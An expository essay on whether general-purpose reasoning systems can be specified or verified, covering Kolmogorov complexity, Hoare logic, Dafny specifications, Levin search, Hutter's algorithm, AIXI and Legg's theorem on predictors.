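# Can a General-Purpose Reasoning System Be Specified or Verified When the Space of Possible Programs Is Unbounded?

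## What do "specify", "verify" and "any possible program" mean?

An ordinary program does one fixed job, such as running a payroll or planning a route, while a general-purpose system is meant to handle problems of any kind, including writing other programs. Some people argue that a machine able to produce any possible software would have to be infinitely complex, so nobody could write it down or check it. The argument matters more now that large language models write software on request, because it seems to rule out any proof about what such systems do.

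The question draws on two fields. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, studies what programs can do with no limit on time or memory. Formal verification, which took shape in the late 1960s, studies how to prove that a program does what its author intended. Both fields give narrow meanings to everyday words, and whether the argument holds depends on which meanings the reader uses.

### Programs and the universal machine

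A program is a finite string of symbols, which a computer stores as 0s and 1s whatever language it was written in. These strings have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many programs, though each one is finite, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers and each one is finite. All programs can be put in a single list. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg orders binary strings by length and then alphabetically: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every program that anyone will ever write appears a finite distance from the start of that list, although most of the strings in it are gibberish.

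Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, did much the same with numbers. He described each of his imaginary computing machines by a table of rules, then turned the table into one whole number. One machine, which prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a 47-digit number.

Once a machine is written as a string or a number, another machine can take it as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, a single program with a fixed table of rules that can run any other program it receives as data. Its tape begins with the description of some other machine. At each step, the universal machine finds the rule in that description for the current state and symbol, carries it out and writes down the new situation. An everyday computer can also run any program it receives as data, within the limits of its memory.

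### Kolmogorov complexity

"Complex" also has an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A program that prints a million zeros needs only a few fixed instructions and the number one million, which fits into 20 binary digits. A record of a million fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, is just as long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will produce it. The best program is then an instruction to print, followed by all million digits.

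The "almost certainly" follows from a counting argument, which *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives in general form. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records of a million tosses, and fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than such a record. Each program produces at most one record, so fewer than one record in a million can have a program that much shorter. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) likewise states that very regular strings have low complexity, while most strings have a complexity about equal to their own length.

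The length of the shortest program for a given output depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference has a fixed limit. Anyone can write an interpreter for the second language in the first and put it in front of any program in the second. The interpreter's length is the same whatever program follows it, so switching to the first language adds at most that length. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains the limit this way and credits the theorem to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who found it independently in the 1960s. The claim that a program able to produce all software would be infinitely complex therefore means that no finite string is such a program.

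### Specification

A specification states exactly what a program must do, so that anyone can judge whether the program is right or wrong. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave it a form that programmers still use, in which one assertion, the precondition, describes the values before the program starts and another, the postcondition, describes the values after it finishes. Neither has to describe how the program gets from one to the other. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) requires a specification to leave this out, relating only input and output and fitting any correct implementation.

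Sorting is the standard example. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses two conditions to define a sorting routine in Rocq, a proof assistant (software in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof). For every input list, the output must be in increasing order, and it must be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same items the same number of times.

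If a specification includes only the condition about order, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The condition about the items is also insufficient by itself, since a program that returns the list unchanged satisfies it. For lists of whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one correct output for each input.

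Programs like the empty-list one also turn up in collections of verified code. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 small programs that had already passed the checks of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For 3,323 of them, the specification allowed more than one output on some input. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given height, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The researchers' tool replaced the calculation with code that returns 0, and Dafny accepted that too, although the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1.

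Most of the 3,323 specifications were already labelled weak in the benchmarks they came from, and a loose specification is not always a mistake. A request for any prime number above a thousand, for example, has many right answers. Silva and colleagues also overturned the existing label for 638 programs, including the ladder program. This number is more telling, because people and language models had looked at such specifications and misjudged how much they constrained the result.

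### Verification, and whether an answer comes

Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a program meets its specification. Testing checks only a sample of cases. A sorting routine has to work on infinitely many lists, but a tester can try only finitely many, after which, as Hoare put it, the programmer believes that the program will always work. Hoare proposed deducing what a program will do from its text instead. The text and the rules of the programming language determine everything the program will do, so a proof can cover every input at once.

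Such a proof may not show whether the program ever finishes. A program is partially correct if any answer it gives is right, and totally correct if it also always gives an answer.

Hoare's worked example shows the gap. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder of x and a quotient of 0, then subtracts y from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient as long as the remainder is at least y. When x is 7 and y is 2, the remainder goes 7, 5, 3, 1 and the quotient ends at 3. Hoare proved that at the end x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, and that the remainder is smaller than y.

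If y is 0, each subtraction leaves the remainder unchanged and the program runs forever. The theorem is still true, because Hoare stated that it covers only runs that end. A program that only loops forever is likewise partially correct for every specification. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended the method so that one proof covers both correctness and termination, and Dafny requires proof of both.

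### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program or procedure that takes a program and a specification and reports whether the program meets the specification. It is sound if it never approves a program that violates its specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets its specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

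Practical tools are designed to be sound but are incomplete. Silva and colleagues describe a Dafny program that adds up neighbouring numbers in a list. Its specification fixes the length of the output and every element in it, so only one output is possible. Dafny still failed to prove that any two permitted outputs must be equal. It could prove that they agreed element by element, but it did not conclude that the two lists were equal until somebody added a few lines spelling out that step. When a verifier of this kind rejects a program, it has found no proof, but the program may still be correct.

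### Three readings of "any possible program"

The phrase "able to produce any possible program" can mean that a machine runs any program it receives, as the universal machine does. All the variety then comes from whoever supplies the programs.

It can also mean that a machine lists all programs. The machine only has to count upwards in binary, and a beginner could write the code for that. The output would include every tax calculator and chess engine that anyone will ever write, but most of it would be gibberish, with no labels to show which string is which.

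It can also mean that a machine finds the right program for any request. People want this from a general-purpose system, and it requires far more than running or listing programs. It requires a specification that defines "right" and some way of telling good candidates from bad ones. No machine can do this for every request, because some requests have no right program. The best-known example is the halting problem, which Turing's paper led to and which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A fair version of the demand therefore covers only requests that some program can fulfil. A result about how hard it is to find programs has no bearing on how hard it is to run or list them.

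### Undecidable, unprovable, intractable

Three different kinds of obstacle often go under the one word "impossible".

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. For example, no program can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers (Poonen, 2012, *Undecidable problems*).

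A statement is unprovable from a set of axioms if no proof of it exists using only those axioms. For example, the continuum hypothesis is the statement that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is unprovable from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent.

A problem is intractable if a program could solve it in principle, but would need time or memory that grows too fast to be practical. Legg counts 2^(n+1) − 1 binary strings of up to n bits. For 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, that is about 2.5 × 10^30 candidate programs. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 80,000 years, and each additional bit would double that time.

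Some mathematicians also use "undecidable" to mean "unprovable", but *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) and Poonen each set out the two senses separately. A single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in the sense used here. One program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is correct, even if nobody can tell which. The same is true of any finite number of questions, because some program prints exactly the right list of answers. So whether one particular program meets one particular specification is never undecidable. At worst, the answer is unprovable from the axioms being used or impractical to find.

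The two notions are connected, but only in one direction. Poonen shows that if a program can list a set of axioms, and the axioms never prove a wrong answer, then any undecidable class contains infinitely many questions that those axioms cannot settle. If the axioms settled every question in the class, a program could answer each one by generating theorems until it reached the answer, and the class would be decidable.

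The converse fails. Shiraishi (2026), in the quantum physics preprint *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studies square grids of particles and asks whether all the interactions between neighbours can reach their lowest energy at the same time, on grids of every size. If the number of states per particle is fixed, the question is decidable, because there is a finite grid size at which any system that passes will also pass at every other size. Shiraishi also constructs a particular system for which, if ZFC is consistent, the answer is yes but ZFC cannot prove it. The interactions in that system encode a search for a contradiction in ZFC, so a proof in ZFC that the answer is yes would amount to ZFC proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent theory of this kind. ZFC therefore cannot prove that any particular grid size is large enough to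 settle the question, although such a size exists.

### The question in these terms

Someone who says that a general-purpose system can be neither specified nor verified may be making any of four claims. The first is that no finite program of this kind exists. The second is that one exists but finding it is intractable. The third is that no verifier is both sound and complete for all programs, which is a claim about an undecidable class. The fourth is that one particular system cannot be proved correct. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. The question is which of them the known theorems support, whether they support it for running, listing or finding programs, and how much someone with one system, one specification and limited time can still do.

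## Would a program able to produce any possible software be infinitely complex?

The claim that no finite general-purpose program exists usually rests on an idea about makers and the things they make. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. There is no limit to how many programs are possible, or to how complex they can be.
2. A machine that makes something must already contain a complete description of it, so the machine is at least as complex as the thing it makes.
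3. A machine that could make every program would therefore have to be more complex than any finite program.
4. Nobody can write down or check something that has no finite description.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the reasoning exact. By the same counting argument as for the coin tosses, for every number n some string has a complexity of at least n bits. If a maker had to be at least as complex as each thing it makes, a maker of all strings would need a complexity above every n, which no finite program has. The inference is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether a maker must be at least as complex as what it makes.

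The argument seems to have no standard academic statement. The closest is in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture by the mathematician von Neumann. He rejected the tempting idea that machines should get simpler from one generation to the next because a machine must somehow contain a complete description of any machine it produces. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and complicated species have evolved from simpler ones.

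Otherwise, the argument appears in informal writing, often in a milder form. In a 2015 forum discussion, a programmer who admired people who could handle very complex algorithms wrote that he had thought AI was the hardest programming problem, and so "just more of that". On this view, the complexity need not be infinite, but people have to write all of it by hand.

*Why it is Impossible to Program a General AI Using Conventional Methods*, an online essay, offers a different argument, based on the claim that every instruction forbids something. For example, an instruction to add 2 to an input forbids adding 3. A general AI must remain able to do almost anything, so each new rule needs exceptions, which bring their own prohibitions. The universal machine is a counterexample. Its rules never change, but they only determine how it carries out the program on its tape. With one program it saves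 an input, and with another it deletes the same input. The essay ends with a similar point, conceding that one simple starting instruction could generate an unlimited variety of subsystems and leave the parent system as simple as before.

### Listing or running every program takes little code

This Python program lists every string of 0s and 1s, and therefore every program:

```
n = 1
while True:
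    print(bin(n)[3:])
    n += 1
```

The program counts upwards in binary and drops the leading 1 of each number, so 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101 become the empty string, 0, 1, 00 and 01. Its code is 50 characters long, or 400 bits at eight bits per character. It eventually prints strings of a million bits and a billion bits, almost all of them far more complex than the program. It also prints its own code, somewhere after position 2^400 in the list.

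Python is a large piece of software, but its size isn't needed here. Its role is to run a program that it receives as data, and a universal machine that does this can be tiny. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, designed a language with only three constructs. The code 00 begins the definition of a function, 01 applies a function to an argument, and a run of 1s ending in 0 refers to a variable. His universal machine in this language took 236 bits. He later shortened it to 232 bits, or 29 bytes, the space that 29 typed characters occupy, and Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* prints it in full.

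The figure depends on the language, and one could always design a language in which a universal machine takes a single bit. Comparing sizes in other languages helps show whether the figure is small only because of the language chosen. According to IOCCC, the website of a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, the same machine takes 650 bytes in C, not counting layout. Tromp also cites a 5,495-bit universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose wrote out in a book. That machine needs no underlying software, because a person could follow its rules with pencil and paper.

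Before explaining Turing's result, von Neumann asked how one machine could be as effective as any other, including one twice its size. The machine can do this because its user supplies descriptions of the other machines, which it does not itself contain.

He extended this to machines that build machines. He imagined three devices with an unlimited supply of parts: a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller that runs the other two in turn. When the instructions describe all three devices, the constructor builds a new set, the copier duplicates the instructions, and the controller attaches the copy to the new set. The result is a complete replica, including the instructions. If the instructions also describe a fourth device, the three build a machine with more parts than they have.

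A small constructor can build a large machine because the instructions supply the rest of the complexity. In a 1949 lecture published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann pointed out that, on any reasonable view, a description of a machine is as complex as the machine itself.

### What a short program cannot print

A program that takes no input, prints one string and stops cannot print a string much more complex than itself. This theorem is close to the idea that a maker must contain what it makes.

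The proof is short. Call the program p and its output x, and write K(p) and K(x) for their Kolmogorov complexities. By definition, some program of K(p) bits prints the text of p. Put a fixed piece of code in front of that program. The fixed code runs it, treats the text it prints as a new program, and runs that as well. The combination prints x, and its length is K(p) plus the length of the fixed code, c. The shortest program for x cannot be longer than this one, so

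K(x) ≤ K(p) + c.

The constant c is the same for every p and x. Tromp calculates several such constants for his language, and the largest is 657 bits.

The theorem limits the complexity of the output but not its length. One of Tromp's programs is 55 bits long and prints 65,536 ones. The file compressors gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits to describe the same output.

It also leaves three ways to get complex strings from a simple program. The first is to give the program an input, as with a universal machine, because the output can then be about as complex as the program and the input together. The second is to give it a source of randomness. A program that prints a thousand coin tosses is short, but its output almost certainly has a complexity close to 1,000 bits. The third is to print more than one string, as the listing program does.

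Listing works because the theorem applies to the output as a whole, and a part can be more complex than the whole. A program that prints every string of up to 1,000 bits and then stops takes only a few lines, so its complete output is simple, although most of the strings in it have a complexity near 1,000. To print just one of those strings, the program also needs the string's position in the list. In the Python listing, that position is the binary number written as a 1 followed by the string. The position of 0110, for example, is 10110, or 22 in decimal. Stating the position therefore takes as many bits as writing out the string.

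*Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the point with physics. If the laws of nature fit on a sheet of paper, a short program could simulate the entire universe, whose complexity would then be perhaps 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth would be longer, because it would need the same laws and also directions to the Earth, which might take about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms. The 500 is a guess, and nobody knows whether the laws are that simple, but the comparison does not depend on the exact number.

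Eric Holloway's 2018 fable for Mind Matters, *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?*, uses the same theorem. An inventor offers a king a machine that will produce new inventions forever, and the king's adviser objects. Suppose the shortest recipe for the machine has 100 lines and the machine has already produced 1,000 inventions. Each invention contains a step that none of the others has, so the shortest recipe for all of them together must have at least 1,000 lines. But the 100-line machine produced them all, which is a contradiction. Holloway, who wrote the fable to accompany an academic paper on evolutionary algorithms, concludes that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate".

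A short program can produce many different things, so the adviser is wrong to assume that a thousand of them need a thousand lines. Each prime number is in a sense new, because it is not a product of other primes, yet Tromp's 167-bit program goes through the whole numbers endlessly and marks which are prime. The inventions would break the 100-line limit only if their new steps, taken together, were as patternless as coin tosses, and people do not value inventions for being patternless. The inventor also builds randomness into his machine, and the theorem does not cover machines that use randomness.

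The adviser makes a stronger point when he asks how the machine will tell good inventions from bad ones. He says that random combinations of rules are mostly dull or nonsensical.

### The cost of picking out one program

There are 2^1001 − 1 programs of at most 1,000 bits. A request for one of them has to distinguish it from all the others, and b bits can distinguish at most 2^b possibilities, so in general the request needs about 1,000 bits. No encoding avoids this, for the same reason that hardly any record of coin tosses can be produced by a program much shorter than the record.

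A short request can supply a thousand bits, since 125 typed characters could hold them. The number of bits needed grows with the program, however. A request for a patternless 10-megabyte program would have to carry about 80 million bits, making it about as long as the program itself.

Real requests are far shorter because nobody wants an arbitrary program. Useful software is full of patterns, and a request for it can state a condition to meet instead of identifying one particular program. Someone who asks for a sorting routine, for example, will accept any of a huge number of programs that sort.

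Suppose that someone can turn the condition into a test, a program that examines any candidate and always stops with a yes or a no. A search program can then go through the list of all programs, apply the test to each and print the first one that passes. It consists of the test and a few fixed lines of code. If any program passes, the search prints one string and stops, so the theorem about outputs applies. With T for the test, q for the first program to pass, and d for a constant that covers the fixed lines,

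K(q) ≤ K(T) + d.

The program q may be very long, for instance because the test requires quick answers and all the shorter candidates are too slow. But its complexity is at most that of the test plus the constant. So if every general-purpose system must be enormously complex, no short test can recognise one.

The search could easily take longer than the age of the universe, and even Levin search, which divides running time among the candidates, does not make it fast in general. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig argue that if AI means finding the best program for a given computer, it is possible by definition. A computer with k bits of storage has exactly 2^k possible programs, so it is enough to list them all and test each one. They concede that this might not be feasible for large k. The number of programs on any particular computer is therefore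 finite, but even a single kilobyte of storage, or 8,192 bits, allows about 10^2466 programs, which is far too many to search.

In a forum exchange, one participant applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The participant argued that a superintelligence cannot be more complex than a program that goes through all programs in order and tests each one on hard questions, and guessed that this program would take less than a megabyte. Somebody else asked how it could set questions it couldn't already answer, and the reply was that it only has to check the answers.

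Another participant objected that the test for a friendly superintelligence, one that acts in people's interests, could be much longer. The person who proposed the search agreed, and suggested the total information in all human brains as an upper limit. A further participant thought even this limit was too low, because the search program would also need a definition of friendliness to pick the right system.

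The inequality supports the original claim, but the megabyte is only a guess, and an exam of hard questions is a weak test. The first program to pass is also the shortest that does, and it may be good at nothing except that exam. Dafny accepted code that returned 0 for the ladder problem for much the same reason. Adding questions rules out more of these programs, but it may also make the test more complex, which raises the limit on the complexity of the program that passes. The theorem then no longer guarantees a simple program, and writing a test that captures what people want is the hard part.

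### Does complexity rule out self-improvement?

A related argument holds that an AI system cannot make itself more intelligent without outside information. It starts from the claim that a closed system, one with no input and no source of randomness, cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky accepts that claim and gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's, though the winner may look intricate.

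Strictly, a closed system can gain a little complexity, because a description of its current state also has to include how many steps it has run. For example, the listing program eventually reaches every string, however complex. But writing the number of steps, t, takes only about log2(t) bits, so a machine that had run a billion steps per second since the Big Bang could have gained about 90 bits.

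The argument uses the halting problem to connect complexity to intelligence. A program that correctly predicts halting for every program up to some size cannot be much smaller than that size. According to the argument, a system therefore has to become more complex to solve more problems, and a closed system cannot become more complex.

Yudkowsky replies that the conclusion does not follow. The halting result sets an upper limit on what a system of a given complexity can do, but a system is not guaranteed to come close to that limit. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Adding complexity also does not necessarily add ability, since random bits can make a system more complex without making it more capable.

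He also thinks observing the world would not help much with mathematics, because a closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every observation it might make and its own reaction to each. He accepts that, without input, a self-improving system should still be unable to work out the longest time that any 100-state Turing machine that halts can run. But that limit is far beyond human ability, so it does not show that a system must stay as it began.

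The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a later version of the argument, from a Twitter user, that replaces the halting problem with prediction. The user argues that intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly, that a better predictor has to be more complex, and that no program can output one more complex than itself. It would follow that no program can output a better predictor than itself.

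The post accepts the limit on outputs but argues that better predictors don't have to be more complex. An ideal reasoner can have a short description, whereas describing a poor one takes extra bits to specify each mistake and the situation in which it occurs.

A commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and joins them with straight lines. Another calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program predicts better, although it needs far less data.

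The argument is stronger if the original program is the shortest possible for its level of accuracy, and some commenters thought the argument implicitly assumed this. Any more accurate program must then be at least as long, so the original could output one only if the new program is longer by no more than the small constant. But another commenter points out that an AI system written by people is unlikely to be the shortest possible, and a system that is longer than necessary has room to improve. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a high complexity must itself be complex, but a system can improve at its tasks without being able to learn all those sequences.

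Kolmogorov complexity also does not measure running time. If a program replaces itself with a version that gives the same answers a thousand times faster, its complexity has not increased, but most people would call the change an improvement.

### Where a learned system's complexity comes from

The reply to the programmer who saw AI as more of the same hard programming addressed a different assumption, that people have to type in everything a program contains. According to the reply, people in modern AI write a relatively short program that then learns most of the information from millions of examples, and the human brain also starts from a fairly short source code, in DNA.

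Training is a program that takes data as input and outputs the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The theorem about outputs therefore implies that the parameters can be at most about as complex as the training code, the data and any random numbers combined.

Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines of training code with 40 characters in each line, or 3.2 million bits in total. The code trains a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which take up 112 billion bits. The parameters contain patterns, so their complexity is lower than 112 billion bits, but no general method can calculate how much lower. Apart from a small constant, any complexity beyond the code's 3.2 million bits must have come from the data or the random numbers used in training. Training programs usually generate their random numbers from one short starting value, which adds very little.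 For example, a language model can name the capital of almost any country because the names were in its training data, even though no programmer typed a list of capitals into the code.

So the builders of a learned system never write most of it. The result is a finite file that anyone can store and copy, but a finite description can still be long or hard to read. In 1948, von Neumann discussed how people see that two different shapes are alike. He thought it quite possible that no exact definition of this likeness is simpler than a complete description of the connections in the visual part of the brain. Similarly, there may be no exact account of a trained model's behaviour that is much shorter than its file of parameters.

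## Can one short program solve every problem it is given?

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are right by multiplying them. One short program can, in principle, solve problems like this by running all other programs until one produces an answer that passes the check. It has to divide its time among them because some never stop, and no general method can pick those out in advance.

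### Levin search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin published a way to divide the time in 1973. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it for problems in which a function g is quick to calculate and the task is to find an input y that gives a required output x. In the factoring example, g multiplies two numbers and x is 8,051. One version of the search works in phases:

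1. In phase i, run every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l) steps, where l is that program's length in bits. The steps include checking its answer.
2. If a program stops with an answer y and g(y) equals x, print y and stop.
3. If no answer passes, start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

In phase 10, for example, a 5-bit program gets 32 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. The programs must be written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The shares 2^(−l) then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total.

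Suppose an l-bit program needs t steps to produce a right answer and have it checked. The search ends no later than the first phase i in which 2^i is at least 2^l × t. All the phases through that one take fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps in total. If the search runs all the programs side by side instead of restarting them, the bound drops to 2^l × t.

Nobody has to know the successful program beforehand, and the factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If there is a fast factoring method that nobody has discovered, Levin search already uses it, so the search's running time grows no faster than the method's as the numbers get longer.

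The factor is enormous, however. On a computer that carries out 10^18 steps a second, the search takes about a millisecond for each step that a 50-bit program runs. If the program needs a million steps, the search takes about 19 minutes, whereas the program alone would take a trillionth of a second. For a 100-bit program, the search takes about 40,000 years per step. For Tromp's 167-bit program for marking the primes, it takes about 6 × 10^24 years per step.

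In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) studied whether this exponential dependence on program length could be made polynomial, so that running time would grow only as a fixed power of the length. Other researchers have limited the running time by keeping the programs short. Hutter reports that Levin search, "when handled with care", has solved some difficult machine-learning problems.

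Levin search has two other limits. It runs forever if no answer exists, and it returns an answer only to the problem at hand. The check guarantees that this answer is right, but the program that produced it may fail on the next problem.

### Hutter's algorithm

Some problems have an exact specification but no quick check. Hutter's example is multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The standard method takes about 2n^3 steps, and a faster one takes a constant times n^2.81. Hutter knew of no check faster than the second method, and Levin search would have to repeat the check for a huge number of candidates.

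His own algorithm looks for proofs about programs instead of checking their answers. It starts from a specification, which can be a slow program that is known to be right, and runs three processes at once:

1. The first process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the result that the specification requires, within a stated time limit t_p, and puts each such program on a list.
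2. The second process, also with 10%, calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the current input x and keeps track of the lowest.
3. The third process, with the remaining 80%, runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then restarts with 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, changing to a better program when the second process finds one. When a program finishes, its output is the answer.

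For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Restarting with doubled limits can make it take 4 times as long, and having only 80% of the computer's time raises this to 5. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. Time limits are usually quick to calculate, so the first term dominates for large inputs. If someone proved tomorrow that a new method multiplies matrices in about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would already take at most five times that proven limit, plus the other two terms.

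Those terms make the algorithm useless in practice. If the shortest proof about p has L bits, c is 40 × 2^(L+1), multiplied by a further factor for checking the proofs. For a 1,000-bit proof, c is about 10^303 before including that factor. Hutter calls his bounds tremendous. The proofs do not depend on the input, so a version that stores them would need to find them only once, but even that would take too long to be feasible.

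The algorithm also considers only programs with proofs of correctness and running time. This restriction avoids a conflict with Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter argues that the restriction is often weak, since people who design an algorithm for an exactly stated problem usually prove that it works. But if no program has such a proof, the bound gives no guarantee. Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all".

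Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that although Hutter's algorithm runs only programs proven correct, the formal system that supplies those proofs cannot prove the algorithm itself correct. Hutter's argument that the algorithm meets its specification is sound only if the system is consistent, because otherwise the first process could find a "proof" that a wrong program is right. A proof of the algorithm's correctness inside the system would therefore prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

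Hutter's result also suggests that a program can be fast without growing ever longer to cover special cases. If his algorithm starts from the shortest program that provably meets the specification, the combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program. It is also as fast as any program proven to meet the specification, apart from the factor of 5 and the other two terms.

### AIXI

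Levin's and Hutter's algorithms both need the problem stated exactly, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to work out for itself how that world behaves. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on Algorithmic Probability* proposed an ideal agent for this situation, usually known as AIXI. It receives observations and rewards, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible.

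AIXI predicts the consequences of its actions using Ray Solomonoff's method. The method considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight with each additional bit of length. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all these weighted programs.

AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) explains that the weights are not computable and that programs can only approximate them. This is due to the halting problem. No general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps is about to print exactly the observed data or will run forever without printing anything.

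Hutter also constructed a time-limited version, which is a program. Given a maximum length l and a maximum time t, it outperforms any other agent within those limits. Its own computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, and for agents of up to one kilobyte, the factor 2^l is again about 10^2466.

### Legg's theorem on predictors

Levin search can keep running until an answer passes the check, but a weather forecaster has to commit to a forecast before it can be checked. Legg showed in 2006 that prediction also differs in principle from problems whose answers can be checked first, even with unlimited time and memory.

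In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always stops with a prediction of the next bit. It learns an infinite sequence if its predictions are all correct from some point on, even if nobody knows when that point comes. The Kolmogorov complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and sequences that no program can print are excluded.

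Every such sequence has a predictor that learns it, because a predictor can contain the program that prints the sequence and run it to get the next bit. A simple predictor can also learn very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, but a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth bit.

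But no predictor learns every sequence. For any predictor p, the following procedure prints a sequence on which p is always wrong:

1. Run p on the empty string and print the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run p on everything printed so far and print the opposite of its prediction.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

Suppose p predicts 0 for the first bit and afterwards always predicts that the previous bit will repeat. The procedure prints 1 because p predicted 0. Then p predicts 1 and the procedure prints 0, and next p predicts 0 and the procedure prints 1. The result is the sequence 101010 and so on. In this sequence p predicts every bit incorrectly, although many other simple predictors would learn it.

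The argument also applies to predictors that use randomness. The procedure can estimate which bit p is less likely to predict and print that one, so p does no better than tossing a coin.

The procedure consists of p and a few fixed lines of code. Call the sequence it prints s. If c is the length of the fixed lines, and the procedure uses the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, then

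K(s) ≤ K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits. It never learns s, so the complexity of s must be greater than n. Combining the two gives

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself.

This bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor that is only slightly longer. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. Among those h, it finds the first in the list whose first k bits match the sequence so far, and copies that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits, and any whose output differs from the sequence have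 already failed to match.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so h can be written in little more than n bits. For n = 1,000, Legg's formula gives about 1,021 bits plus a constant. But nobody knows how to find h, since that would require knowing which programs eventually stop printing. Legg's construction therefore shows that a predictor exists but gives no practical way to write it. He also proved that beyond a certain n, no proof can identify such a predictor.

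No finite predictor p can learn every sequence that a program can print, because it would have to satisfy K(p) > n − c for every n. This is the closest theorem to the claim that a general-purpose system would be infinitely complex. It applies only to a system that has to learn every computable sequence. For any chosen complexity limit, it still allows a finite predictor that learns every sequence up to that limit.

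### How much Legg's limit matters

A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes. A program of that size would have 50 billion lines of 40 characters. Legg's theorem implies that such a model cannot learn every sequence whose complexity is somewhat greater than 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The theorem doesn't settle whether the model could learn every sequence that a program of a billion lines can print, and having enough bits doesn't guarantee that it could.

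The limit also applies to people, as long as some program could simulate their predictions. If a person writes down a prediction for each bit, and an opponent reads it before revealing the opposite bit, the person is wrong every time. That is little evidence about how well the person can forecast the weather, because the weather does not depend on the forecast. Legg's procedure works in the same way as the opponent, running the predictor at each step and then outputting the opposite bit.

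Legg also showed that any sequence that only a complex predictor can learn is extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first one whose output matches the bits so far, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. Any sequence it cannot learn must therefore take at least 2^n steps to reach its nth bit for infinitely many n. Legg describes such sequences as practically impossible to compute.

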